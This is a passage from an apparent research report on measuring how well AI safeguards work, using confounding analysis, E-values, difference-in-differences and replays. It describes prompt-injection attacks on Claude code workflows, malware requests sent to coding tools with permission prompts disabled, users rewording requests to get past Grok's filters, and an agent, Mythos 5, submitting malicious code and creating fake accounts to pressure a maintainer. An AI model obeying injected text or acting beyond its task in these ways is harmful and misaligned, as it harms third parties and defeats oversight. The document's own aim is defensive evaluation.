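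| | ambient-code | datadog-agent | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, version not given | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Where the attacker's text appeared | Project's guidance file | Body of an issue | Title of an issue, pasted into the prompt |
| What the text asked for | Vandalise a page, post a false approval | Relabel all issues, edit an ownership file | Install a software package |
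| What the workflow permitted | Reading and commenting | Limited, no sensitive secrets | Running commands, editing files, browsing the web |
| Claude's response | Refused | Refused | Complied |

The model at ambient-code may have been harder to fool than the one at Cline. But the requests also differed. hackerbot-claw asked for strange and conspicuous things, and at Datadog it openly told Claude to disregard its instructions, while the Cline attacker presented the installation as a routine technical step. Where the text appeared may have mattered too. With only three deployments and at least three plausible explanations for Claude's responses, we can't tell which is right. Claude's permissions probably explain less about whether it complied, but they do explain why complying did so much damage at Cline.

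The date listed for an incident can be the wrong date for recording the target's safeguards. The AI Incident Database dates the Cline case (*Incident 1680*) to 17 February, when the unauthorised version came out. A researcher who looked up Cline's defences on that date would find no Claude workflow, because the maintainers had removed it eight days earlier.

A setting can also look stricter than it is. Anthropic's software was supposed to let only people with editing rights start a workflow, unless the project chose otherwise. *Claude Code Action Hijack* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026) reports that the researcher RyotaK found a way for outsiders to bypass this check. Anthropic closed the gap within four days of his report in January 2026, and he published his findings in June. Before the fix, a spreadsheet of incidents could have listed a project as "trusted users only" when anyone could start its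 workflow.

### How a useful safeguard can look harmful

In the cases so far, the difference between attacks may have made a safeguard look better than it is. The opposite can also happen. Suppose skilled attackers prefer valuable targets, and the owners of valuable targets install more safeguards. In this invented example, 100 attackers try guarded deployments and another 100 try unguarded ones:

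| | Guarded | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) | 14 of 20 succeed (70%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 2 of 20 succeed (10%) | 16 of 80 succeed (20%) |
| All attackers | 42 of 100 succeed (42%) | 30 of 100 succeed (30%) |

The safeguard lowers the success rate of both groups of attackers, but the guarded deployments still fall more often overall. This happens because they face four times as many skilled attackers. Statisticians call this the Yule–Simpson paradox. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses it to show that a single hidden factor with only two values can reverse an association.

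If the guarded deployments had lacked their safeguard, attackers would have succeeded in 56 of the 80 skilled attempts and 4 of the 20 unskilled ones, or 60% of the time. The safeguard's effect on attempts against guarded deployments is $0.60 - 0.42 = 0.18$. But even without any safeguards, the two groups' success rates would have differed by $0.30 - 0.60 = -0.30$, because the guarded group faced a larger share of skilled attackers. The two terms add up to the misleading $-0.12$ in the bottom row, and they correspond to the two brackets of the formula that separates a safeguard's effect from the difference between groups.

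Stratification means comparing guarded and unguarded deployments within each group of similar attackers, then averaging the results using the same mix of attackers for both. If half of the attackers are skilled, the success rates are 30% with the safeguard and 45% without it, an effect of 15 percentage points. This is easy when the records label each attacker as skilled or unskilled, but real incident reports seldom do. How far an attacker got can't stand in for skill, because it depends on the safeguard. Stratification also can't help when a group contains only guarded or only unguarded deployments, as happens in the hackerbot-claw campaign when the attacks are sorted by technique.

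It also needs far more cases than such campaigns supply. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes a planned study of whether AI systems with less human oversight cause more harm. Srivastava and Sah want more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with plenty of oversight. They note that organisations whose systems have more oversight may differ from the others in size, appetite for risk and regulatory scrutiny. Splitting the data by each of these differences would soon leave some groups with very few incidents.

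### Firms with more precautions and more incidents

This reversal has appeared in ordinary computer security. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used an official survey that asked Israeli businesses which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had dealt with a cyber attack in the past year. Among 993 firms, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, even after the researchers adjusted for firm size, industry and internet use.

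Gandal and colleagues give two reasons why firms with passwords and antivirus software reported more attacks, and they don't think these measures attract hackers. Some firms are more attractive to attackers in ways that the adjustment doesn't fully capture, and those firms protect themselves more. Others buy protection because somebody has just attacked them. The survey didn't record when a firm adopted each measure, so it can't show whether the attack or the protection came first. A third possible reason is that firms with better monitoring notice more attacks, since the survey counted failed attacks that a firm had to deal with as well as successful ones.

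*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) documents the second mechanism directly. The study matched each of 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had reported no attack. In 2018 the two groups had almost identical protection, averaging about 2.5 security products per organisation. By 2022 the attacked organisations averaged 6.5 products and the others 5.1. The attacked group also covered more kinds of protection, and that gap is statistically clearer than the gap in the number of products. Someone who surveyed these organisations only in 2022 would find the victims better protected.

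AI deployments change even faster after an attack. Datadog merged a fix for its vulnerable workflow on the day of the attack, and ambient-code disabled its Claude reviewer. A database that recorded the settings a week later would list the wrong safeguards for both incidents.

To get round the timing problem, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much protection a firm has but affects its incidents in no other way. Theirs was whether the firm said it had fully implemented government security guidance from 2017, well before the period that the survey asked about. The firms that had done so took 15.8 precautions on average and 42% of them reported an incident. The others took 14.7 precautions and 49% reported one. If the guidance matters only through the precautions, then 1.1 extra precautions account for a drop of 7 points, or about 6 points each:

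$$\frac{0.42 - 0.49}{15.8 - 14.7} \approx -0.06$$

After Gandal and colleagues adjust for the firms' characteristics, their estimate is $-0.047$, which changes the sign from harmful to protective. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points fewer incidents per precaution to 1 point more.

The assumption behind it is also debatable. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and consider it reasonable to assume that vigilance protects a firm only through the precautions. But a vigilant firm probably does other useful things that 20 yes-or-no questions miss, such as acting quickly on a warning, and their effect is counted as part of the effect of the listed precautions. Gandal and colleagues accept that some firms may also have followed the guidance because of an earlier attack, and argue that this makes their estimate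 too small. The reversal of the sign seems believable to me only when combined with the ransomware study's evidence on timing, and the exact size of the effect is much less certain.

### Comparing only targets that somebody attacked

Some confounding arises because attackers never try many of the targets. One remedy is to look only at the targets that an attacker demonstrably tried. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) did this at Microsoft, and also made the simpler comparison across all accounts. Multifactor authentication, the safeguard they studied, requires a second proof of identity besides the password, usually a code sent to the user's phone.

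The simpler comparison covers business accounts between April and September 2022. Microsoft's specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity and decided which ones an intruder had entered. They couldn't review every account, so Meyer and colleagues scaled up the count with a method that epidemiologists use for under-reported behaviour such as drug use. They divided the number of compromised accounts the specialists found by the estimated share of all compromised accounts that this number represented.

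| | Compromised accounts found | Estimated total | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With multifactor authentication | 1,525 | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without it | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

This gives a risk reduction of $1 - 0.0079/1.0071$, or 99.2%. The estimate has a denominator, which most incident data lack, but it doesn't adjust for anything. Each customer's administrator decides whether to require the second proof. The safeguard will look better than it is if mainly careful administrators require it, and worse than it is if administrators reserve it for the accounts most worth stealing.

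For the second comparison, Meyer and colleagues started from 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked. Attackers had tried the leaked password on 7,861 accounts in this group that had multifactor authentication, and the safeguard stopped 98.6% of these attacks. A lack of attacks therefore can't explain the result, but the study reports no matching group without the safeguard. The abstract calls the figure a reduction in risk, which is correct only if nearly all of the attacks would have succeeded without the safeguard. That is a reasonable guess when the attacker already has a valid password, though other checks on suspicious logins might have stopped some of the attacks.

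The same approach would work for AI if researchers had a set of attacks that almost always succeed against an unprotected model. They could then estimate a safeguard's effect from its failure rate alone. Khan's test of the Cline workflow is a small example of the first step, because it showed that the attack worked on that deployment before anyone asked what would have stopped it.

Even among targets that were attacked, the attackers can differ. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which login challenges and multifactor authentication stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. A company that mostly faces targeted attacks would therefore measure a much lower success rate than one that mostly faces automated attacks, even if both used the same safeguard. Restricting the data to attacked targets also hides deterrence. If an attacker sees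 a safeguard and goes elsewhere, the safeguard has fully protected that target, but the data leave it out.

### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

When nobody has measured the likely confounder, an analyst can still calculate how strong it would have to be to create the observed difference by itself. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit from two numbers. For a hidden factor with two values, such as skilled and unskilled, $RR_{EU}$ is how many times more common the factor is in one group of targets than in the other. $RR_{UD}$ is how many times more likely an attack is to succeed when the factor is present. Confounding can then multiply the observed risk ratio by at most

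$$B = \frac{RR_{EU}\times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU}+RR_{UD}-1}.$$

Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time against unguarded deployments and 10% against guarded ones, a risk ratio of 3. If skilled attackers are twice as common among the unguarded and succeed four times as often as unskilled ones, $B$ is $8/5 = 1.6$. Skill could then raise the ratio from about 1.9 to 3, but it couldn't explain the whole difference. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) uses the same two values for smoking, a possible explanation for why formula-fed infants die of respiratory disease more often than breastfed ones. At those values, smoking couldn't explain the whole association either.

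The E-value is the answer when both numbers are equal. Setting them both to $x$ and $B$ to the observed ratio gives $x^2/(2x-1) = RR$, and solving for $x$ gives

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}.$$

For a risk ratio of 3, the E-value is $3+\sqrt{6}$, or about 5.45. To explain the difference away, a hidden factor would have to be at least 5.45 times as common on one side and raise the success rate at least 5.45-fold. If one number is smaller, the other must be larger, so 4 and 9 would also be enough. For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes the reciprocal, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) recommends also applying the formula to the end of the confidence interval nearest 1, to account for sampling error. If the interval around 3 began at 1.2, the E-value for that end would be about 1.7, so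 a small study can have a high E-value for its estimate and a low one for its interval.

In the invented example of skilled and unskilled attackers, the E-value correctly shows that the result is vulnerable to confounding. The guarded deployments fell 1.4 times as often as the unguarded ones, which gives an E-value of 2.15. Skilled attackers were four times as common at the guarded deployments and up to five times as successful as unskilled attackers, so $B$ is 2.5, enough to reverse the result.

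An E-value of 5.45 is high by medical standards. *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022) cites a survey of published studies in which most E-values were below 2. The same value is less reassuring for attacks on computer systems, because attackers differ so much. In the Google figures, 24% of targeted attacks got through, compared with 4% of bulk phishing attacks, a ratio of six. If targeted attackers were also five times as common against unguarded deployments, that alone could produce a risk ratio of 3.

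A very large effect can withstand confounding. The ratio in Microsoft's comparison across all accounts is about 127, with an E-value of about 254, and it's hard to imagine a difference between administrators that strong, so multifactor authentication almost certainly works. But the E-value only measures how strong a confounder must be to explain away the whole effect, and a much weaker one can still change the effect's size. A confounder that was 10 times as common among accounts without multifactor authentication, and that raised the risk of compromise tenfold, could have inflated the ratio from about 24 to 127. The true risk reduction would then be 96% instead of 99.2%, and about five times as many attacks would get through as the published figure implies.

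The E-value doesn't cover the other problems in these cases, such as unnoticed compromises and precautions taken after an attack. It is also of little use when technique and safeguard coincide completely, as they did in the hackerbot-claw campaign. $RR_{EU}$ is then infinite and $B$ equals $RR_{UD}$, so a technique that is ten times as likely to succeed can by itself create a tenfold difference between the targets. Srivastava and Sah suggest reporting E-values for studies based on AI incident databases, but a database without a denominator can't provide the risk ratio the formula needs.

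## Before-and-after comparisons and replayed attacks

When two deployments differ in many ways, researchers can instead compare a single deployment before and after its provider adds a safeguard on a known date. Features of the system that stayed the same cannot explain a change in how often attacks succeed. Researchers can also replay the same attack with and without the safeguard. Both designs hold more constant than a comparison of the projects that hackerbot-claw attacked, though each has weaknesses.

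### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Suppose a provider adds a classifier to its chat app on 1 March, and the share of attempts that get a harmful answer falls from 30% in February to 18% in March. Some of that 12-point drop may have other causes, such as people using a popular jailbreak less or the provider updating the model in the same week. Difference-in-differences uses a second group to estimate how much would have changed anyway. Here that group could be customers who reach the same model through the developer interface, where the provider added no classifier.

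| | February | March | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app (classifier added) | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Developer interface (no classifier) | 30% | 26% | 4 points |

The estimate is the first fall minus the second:

$$(0.30-0.18)-(0.30-0.26)=0.08$$

The classifier's estimated effect is therefore 8 points, with the other 4 attributed to whatever affected both groups. The estimate combines four measured rates, so it also combines their sampling errors. With 500 attempts per rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 15.6 points.

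The estimate is correct only if the app's rate would also have fallen by 4 points without the classifier. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. The two groups can differ, even greatly, as long as the differences stay the same over time. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the app had the classifier in March. Analysts usually look at earlier months instead. If the two rates rose and fell together from September to February, it's more believable that they would have done so in March.

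When the groups start from different levels, the estimate also depends on whether the analyst measures change in percentage points or as a proportion. Suppose the developer interface had gone from 10% to 8%. Measured in points, it fell by 2, and subtracting that from the app's 12-point fall leaves 10 points for the classifier. Measured as a proportion, it fell by a fifth. The same proportional fall would have taken the app from 30% to 24%, and since the app actually fell to 18%, that leaves 6 points for the classifier.

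The assumption fails when a provider adds a safeguard in response to an attack. Suppose the app's usual rate is 20%, and in February a new jailbreak spreads through a forum and raises it to 30%. The provider adds a classifier that has no effect. By March people have tired of the jailbreak and the app's rate is back at 20%, while the developer interface's rate has stayed at 20% throughout. Difference-in-differences would estimate that the classifier lowered the rate by 10 points. The earlier months would give a warning, because the two groups had already moved apart before the provider added the classifier. A date fixed in advance, such as a scheduled release or the day a law takes effect, is much safer to use than one that followed a crisis.

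### The restrictions on Grok's image editing

The restrictions on Grok in January 2026 followed a surge in requests for sexualised versions of photographs of women and children. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result publicly, so outsiders could count the images. The surge began after Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold increase.

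X responded on 8 January by limiting the account's image creation to paying users. In mid-January it announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reports that X also stopped users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

The best before-and-after figures come from AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 20,000 of the account's images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) puts the share below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Having both measurements from one organisation is important because estimates for the height of the surge vary with the definition. Conger and colleagues put sexualised images of women at 41%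 or more, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted men and children, found 65%.

Neither of AI Forensics' shares is an attack success rate. A refused request produces no image, so it disappears from the numerator and the denominator alike. If people had kept asking for the same things and Grok had kept fulfilling all the other requests, the share $r$ of requests for revealing images that it refused would follow from

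$$\frac{0.53\,(1-r)}{0.53\,(1-r)+0.47}=0.10,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.90$. But the same fall would appear if Grok had refused nothing and nine in ten of the people asking for such images had lost interest. Some of them surely did, since the demand came from a fad that was two weeks old by then. X also stepped in at the height of the surge, as in the example of the useless classifier.

The paywall also changed who was requesting images. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*, verified users made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. In principle, this could explain the whole fall in the share of images showing minimal attire. If 10% of verified users' images had shown minimal attire all along, and 65% of everyone else's, the overall share would have been 53% before the paywall and 10% after it, with no change in what Grok refused. A difference that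 large between the two groups seems unlikely. AI Forensics could check by comparing verified users' images from December with those from January, although the January group would include people who subscribed to keep making images.

The dates also don't cleanly separate the periods before and after the safeguards. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026), from a company that sells tools for detecting AI-made content, reports that X was apparently limiting some requests by 6 January, while users got round the limits by rewording their requests. Treating 8 January as the first day of safeguards would count part of their effect in the "before" period. AI Forensics' first sample ended early enough to avoid this. Its second roughly coincided with the announcement of the general block, so it may mostly reflect the paywall and the earlier filters.

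Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group, and one of the two candidates is Grok's own app and website. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate app still made images for people without a subscription after the paywall went up on X. But people turned away by X could switch to the app or website, which would raise misuse in the comparison group and make the restrictions look more effective than they were. Images in the app are also private, so outsiders can't count them.

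The other candidate is the set of countries where X did not block the generation of revealing images. This is more promising because existing law, rather than the size of each country's surge, decided which countries got the block. It would work only for images made from scratch, since the ban on editing applied everywhere. An analyst would need each requester's country, which X presumably has. Enforcement was also incomplete. TechSpot, a technology news site, relays a finding by The Verge that people in Britain could still undress photographs of real women through X's apps and website. A comparison between countries would therefore estimate the effect of an announced but partly enforced block, which is smaller than the effect of a block that works.

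The public counts show that revealing images fell from half of the account's output to under a tenth within two weeks. The drop is large enough that refusals probably caused some of it, and Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the second restriction. It still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so the refusals covered fewer kinds of images than the victims would have wanted.

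### Switching a safeguard on in random order

X could have learned much more by choosing at random who got the restrictions first. In a staggered rollout, a provider switches a safeguard on for one group of accounts after another, and the groups still waiting show what would have happened without it. Engineers often release software this way to catch faults before they reach everyone. If the order is random, the groups differ only by chance, so analysts don't have to justify the parallel-trends assumption.

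The analyst has to compare each new group with accounts still waiting for the safeguard, not with accounts that already have it. Suppose the first group gets a classifier in March, and its attack success rate rises from 18% in March to 24% in April as attackers learn to evade the classifier. A second group gets the classifier in April, and its rate falls from 26% to 16%. Without the classifier, the second group's rate would have stayed at 26%, so the true effect is a reduction of 10 points. Comparing the second group with the first, whose rate rose by 6 points, gives an estimate of 16 points instead.

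Randomising individual accounts can also make a rollout overstate the classifier's effect. An attacker with five accounts may find that one has no classifier yet and work only from that one, so attempts blocked on protected accounts move to unprotected ones. Randomising by organisation, or treating all the accounts that share a payment card as a group, reduces this problem.

Once a rollout is complete, no comparison group is left. A holdout keeps one, by leaving a small random share of accounts without the new safeguard for some months. Because misuse is rare, a small holdout may contain very little of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 18%, when the protected group is so large that its own sampling error hardly matters, the holdout must contain about

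$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.30\times 0.70}{0.12^2}\approx 114$$

harmful attempts. If one account in 10,000 makes such an attempt each month, a service with 10 million accounts would see about ten a month in a 1% holdout. The experiment would take nearly a year, by which time the attackers and probably the model would have changed.

Holdouts also raise an ethical problem. The provider deliberately withholds from some accounts a safeguard that it believes works, and most of the people harmed are not participants in the experiment. A woman whose photograph someone alters from a holdout account has not consented to the risk, as a patient in a drug trial consents to the chance of getting a placebo. She would be right to ask why the provider left that account without the safeguard.

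One argument for holdouts is that the provider often doesn't know whether the safeguard does more good than harm. Classifiers block legitimate users too, and a useless one can give everyone false confidence for years. The argument is persuasive for staggered rollouts, because no account has the safeguard before launch, so a random order exposes nobody who wasn't already exposed, unless the provider slows the launch for the experiment. It is weaker for a long holdout, where the provider leaves some accounts unprotected after it could have protected them, and it fails when a single successful attack could be catastrophic or when earlier results have already shown that the safeguard works. A sensible compromise would restrict holdouts to minor kinds of misuse, such as spam, and end them as soon as the difference is clear. Providers can also run a new classifier silently on all traffic before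 launch and record what it would have blocked. This shows how often it fires and on whom, but not how anyone reacts to being blocked.

### Running the Nx requests again

In a replay, researchers run a recorded attack again under test conditions. This needs no comparison group. Researchers can send the same text to a model with the safeguard and then without it, or to two different models, so differences between attackers do not affect the results. Replays come closer than any other method to observing both potential outcomes of one attempt.

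McCarty did this with the four requests from the Nx malware. He ran each one through Claude and Gemini on one isolated Mac, using the same options the malware used to switch off permission prompts. He doesn't name the model versions. Success here means roughly that the tool searched the disk and produced a list of files.

| Request | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets and keys | 100%, "several" runs | 0%, refused in "multiple" runs |
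| Authorised security test | 50%, apparently two runs | 100%, number of runs not given |
| Routine search | 0%, "multiple" runs | 20%, 2 of 10 runs |
| Configuration files | 50% in the summary, 2 of 5 runs in the text | 50% in the summary, every run in the text |

With so few runs, most of these percentages are rough. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. Most of the failures had causes other than refusal. Claude refused only the openly criminal first request. Given the third request, it usually searched only its working folder, which was empty, and Gemini couldn't write its list outside its working folder. McCarty points out that a victim's tool would often have started inside a folder full of code, where the same limited search could have turned up passwords. The empty test folder therefore makes the folder restriction look more protective than it was.

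The results for the second request conflict. Wiz found in the leaked answers that mentioning security testing led to refusals, but Claude complied every time McCarty reran that request. Chance could explain the difference. If Claude refused a quarter of the time, the probability of seeing no refusals would be 42% in three runs and about 6% in ten. McCarty's number of reruns may well have been closer to three than to ten.

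McCarty and Wiz may also have been looking at different software. McCarty published his results two weeks after the attack, and victims would have had whatever version and settings they were using at the time. Wiz doesn't say which tool produced the refusals that mentioned security testing, and some may have come from Amazon Q, which McCarty didn't test. Wiz also doesn't give a refusal rate for each wording, so it may only mean that many refusals mentioned the security test. That would not show that this wording was refused more often than the one about wallets.

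The surroundings also differed. A victim's disk held an employer's code and perhaps files of standing instructions for the AI tool, and either could make a request for an unannounced security test look more suspicious. McCarty ran most of his tests in a folder called "safe-room", and at least one Gemini run used a folder whose path included the words "security-audits" and "nx-attack". A model that reads such a path has some reason to think a security researcher is at work and the request is harmless.

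The first request, for wallets, is puzzling in the opposite direction. Claude always refused it in the reruns, while Wiz counted refusals in almost a quarter of Claude interactions in the field. If Claude had refused it just as reliably on victims' machines, wallet requests could have made up only about a quarter of the interactions, even though the attack used no other wording for the first 80 minutes. Either most victims installed Nx later than that, or many tools failed before the model saw the request, or Claude was less strict in the field than on McCarty's Mac. Sorting the leaked answers by wording and tool would probably settle both questions. More reruns might not, because providers withdraw old models and the versions the victims used may no longer be available.

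### Would moderation tools have caught known failures?

Researchers can avoid the problem of withdrawn models by replaying the whole recorded conversation, including the AI system's answers, to a safeguard outside the model. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for classifiers in *RealHarm*. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 harmful chatbot conversations whose actual text was public. They made a harmless version of each, in which the user's messages stayed the same but the chatbot answered properly. They then showed both versions to ten moderation tools and to three general-purpose models instructed to act as moderators.

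| Tool | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Harmless twins flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as moderator | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 | 5 |

The harmless twins are the best part of the design, because without them a tool that flagged everything would look perfect, scoring 68 in the first column. LLM Guard caught three quarters of the failures but flagged half of the harmless conversations, which few companies could tolerate. For the noisiest tools, Le Jeune and colleagues report lower false positive rates than these counts imply, because they divide false alarms by all alarms, not by the 68 harmless conversations. Their rate for LLM Guard is 40% instead of 51%.

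The tools may do worse in practice than the table suggests. Where a tool could not handle a whole conversation, a flag on any message in the harmful version counted as a catch, including a flag on the user's question. In the harmless version, only flags on the chatbot's answers counted as false alarms. A tool that flags every rude question would thus get credit for more catches, and its flags on harmless questions would not count against it. The general-purpose models also had the advantage of instructions listing categories of harm that Le Jeune and colleagues had drawn from the same incidents, and several of the incidents were famous enough that they may have appeared in the models' training data.

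Most of these incidents have little to do with misuse. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 15% of them to intentional abuse, which would be about ten conversations. More than a third involved false information, which a classifier can't recognise without knowing the facts. A tool made to catch threats and insults scores badly on such a collection even if it catches them well. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using the 68 conversations as a quantitative benchmark. The results are more useful for showing which kinds of failure a tool misses.

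A flag on a transcript also doesn't prove that the tool would have prevented the incident. Blocking a message in a live conversation changes what follows, since the user may rephrase, start again or leave.

### A replay that changes one thing at a time

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has replayed one of its own incidents in a way that lets the conversation continue. In July 2026, it was testing how well AI agents could hack, using an exercise in which the agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the agents had real internet access. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, almost all of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code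 to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Nobody had asked for this attack, so it was not misuse in the ordinary sense. The relevant safeguard is the training that should keep a model within the limits of its task. The replay method would be the same for an attack that a person had ordered.

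Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of the work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was the real one. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a second AI system made up realistic responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

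Only the summary changed between levels, so a difference in behaviour would show the effect of the information. Mythos 5 showed no difference and still attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%). Yet when they stopped the task and asked, it needed only about four clarifications to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. A safety test made of such questions would have made the model's behaviour during a task look much safer than it was.

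These figures describe a model that had already prepared its attack. They don't estimate how often a fresh run would end in an attack, and most runs in the original exercise didn't. Even the runs without clarifications were not an exact replay, because the original summary called the maintainer a "persona" and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones. The researchers had also switched off the classifiers that normally block help with hacking, as in the original test. The results therefore reflect training alone, not the protection an ordinary customer's deployment would have had.

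Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour is, and ran eight models through them two to five times each. They measured whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
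| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Mythos 5.1 misbehaved far less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but the models also differ in how often they suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently on a real task. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the drop in misbehavior to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point.

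Anthropic's own simulations suggest a much smaller improvement. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. That is less than a threefold reduction, while the institute's figures imply a two-hundredfold one. The two teams counted different outcomes in different scenarios, but with a gap this wide, neither ratio can be taken as the effect of the new training.

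GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do to real people, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of the main analysis of the replayed incident.

The low rates also have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles or expected to, so its rate might rise above 0% in an easier setting. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs and may have stopped before it reached an attack.

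### What changes when the attack is live

A replay usually leaves out the safeguards that work across accounts. McCarty sent his requests from one machine, a few at a time. During the real attack, AI providers received the same few texts from hundreds of customers within hours, a pattern that account monitoring might catch even if every request looked innocent. A replay can't test this unless the provider takes part and reproduces the traffic as well as the text. Leaving out these safeguards makes the defences look weaker than they are.

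Replaying a fixed attack biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because real attackers adapt. Someone who replayed only the first Nx request against Claude would have recorded a refusal every time and might have called the safeguard perfect. But the attackers released a second request 82 minutes after the first, and Claude complied with the second every time in McCarty's reruns. Gemini always complied with the first. An attacker who sent each tool the wording that worked best on it would have succeeded in all of these tests.

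## Attackers who try again or change models

An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, open another account or try a different model. The outcome of one attempt therefore influences the next, so the attempts in a campaign (a set of attempts by one attacker or with one attack tool) are not independent. This causes problems for both the definition of a safeguard's effect and the usual way of counting successes.

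### When a refusal sends the attacker elsewhere

The definition of $\Delta$ gives each attempt two potential outcomes, one with the safeguard and one without. This assumes that an attempt's outcome depends only on whether that attempt meets the safeguard, and not on whether any other attempt does. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. If $s_j$ is 1 when attempt $j$ meets the safeguard and 0 when it doesn't, the assumption is

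$$Y_i(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n) = Y_i(s_i).$$

Without the assumption of no interference between attempts, an attempt in a set of ten can have up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ potential outcomes, one for each combination of protected and unprotected attempts. The effect of one provider's safeguard then depends on what the other providers do.

The assumption fails when attackers respond to a refusal or a ban by switching to another model, provider or method, which is called displacement. Suppose providers A and B each give harmful help to 60 people a month, and A then adds a safeguard that stops 50 of its 60.

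| | Helped by A | Helped by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| After, if nobody moves | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| After, if 30 people move to B | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| After, if all 50 move to B | 10 | 110 | 120 |

A researcher who looks only at A finds 50 fewer cases a month no matter how many people move to B. A difference-in-differences estimate with B as the comparison group gives a reduction of 50 if nobody moves, 80 if 30 people move and 100 if all 50 do. The true reductions are 50, 20 and 0, so the estimate grows as the benefit shrinks. In general, if the safeguard blocks $k$ people and a share $d$ of them get the same help from B, the true reduction is $k(1-d)$, but the comparison with B gives $k(1+d)$.

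Adding up the cases at A and B can give the wrong answer because attackers can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody counts the requests.

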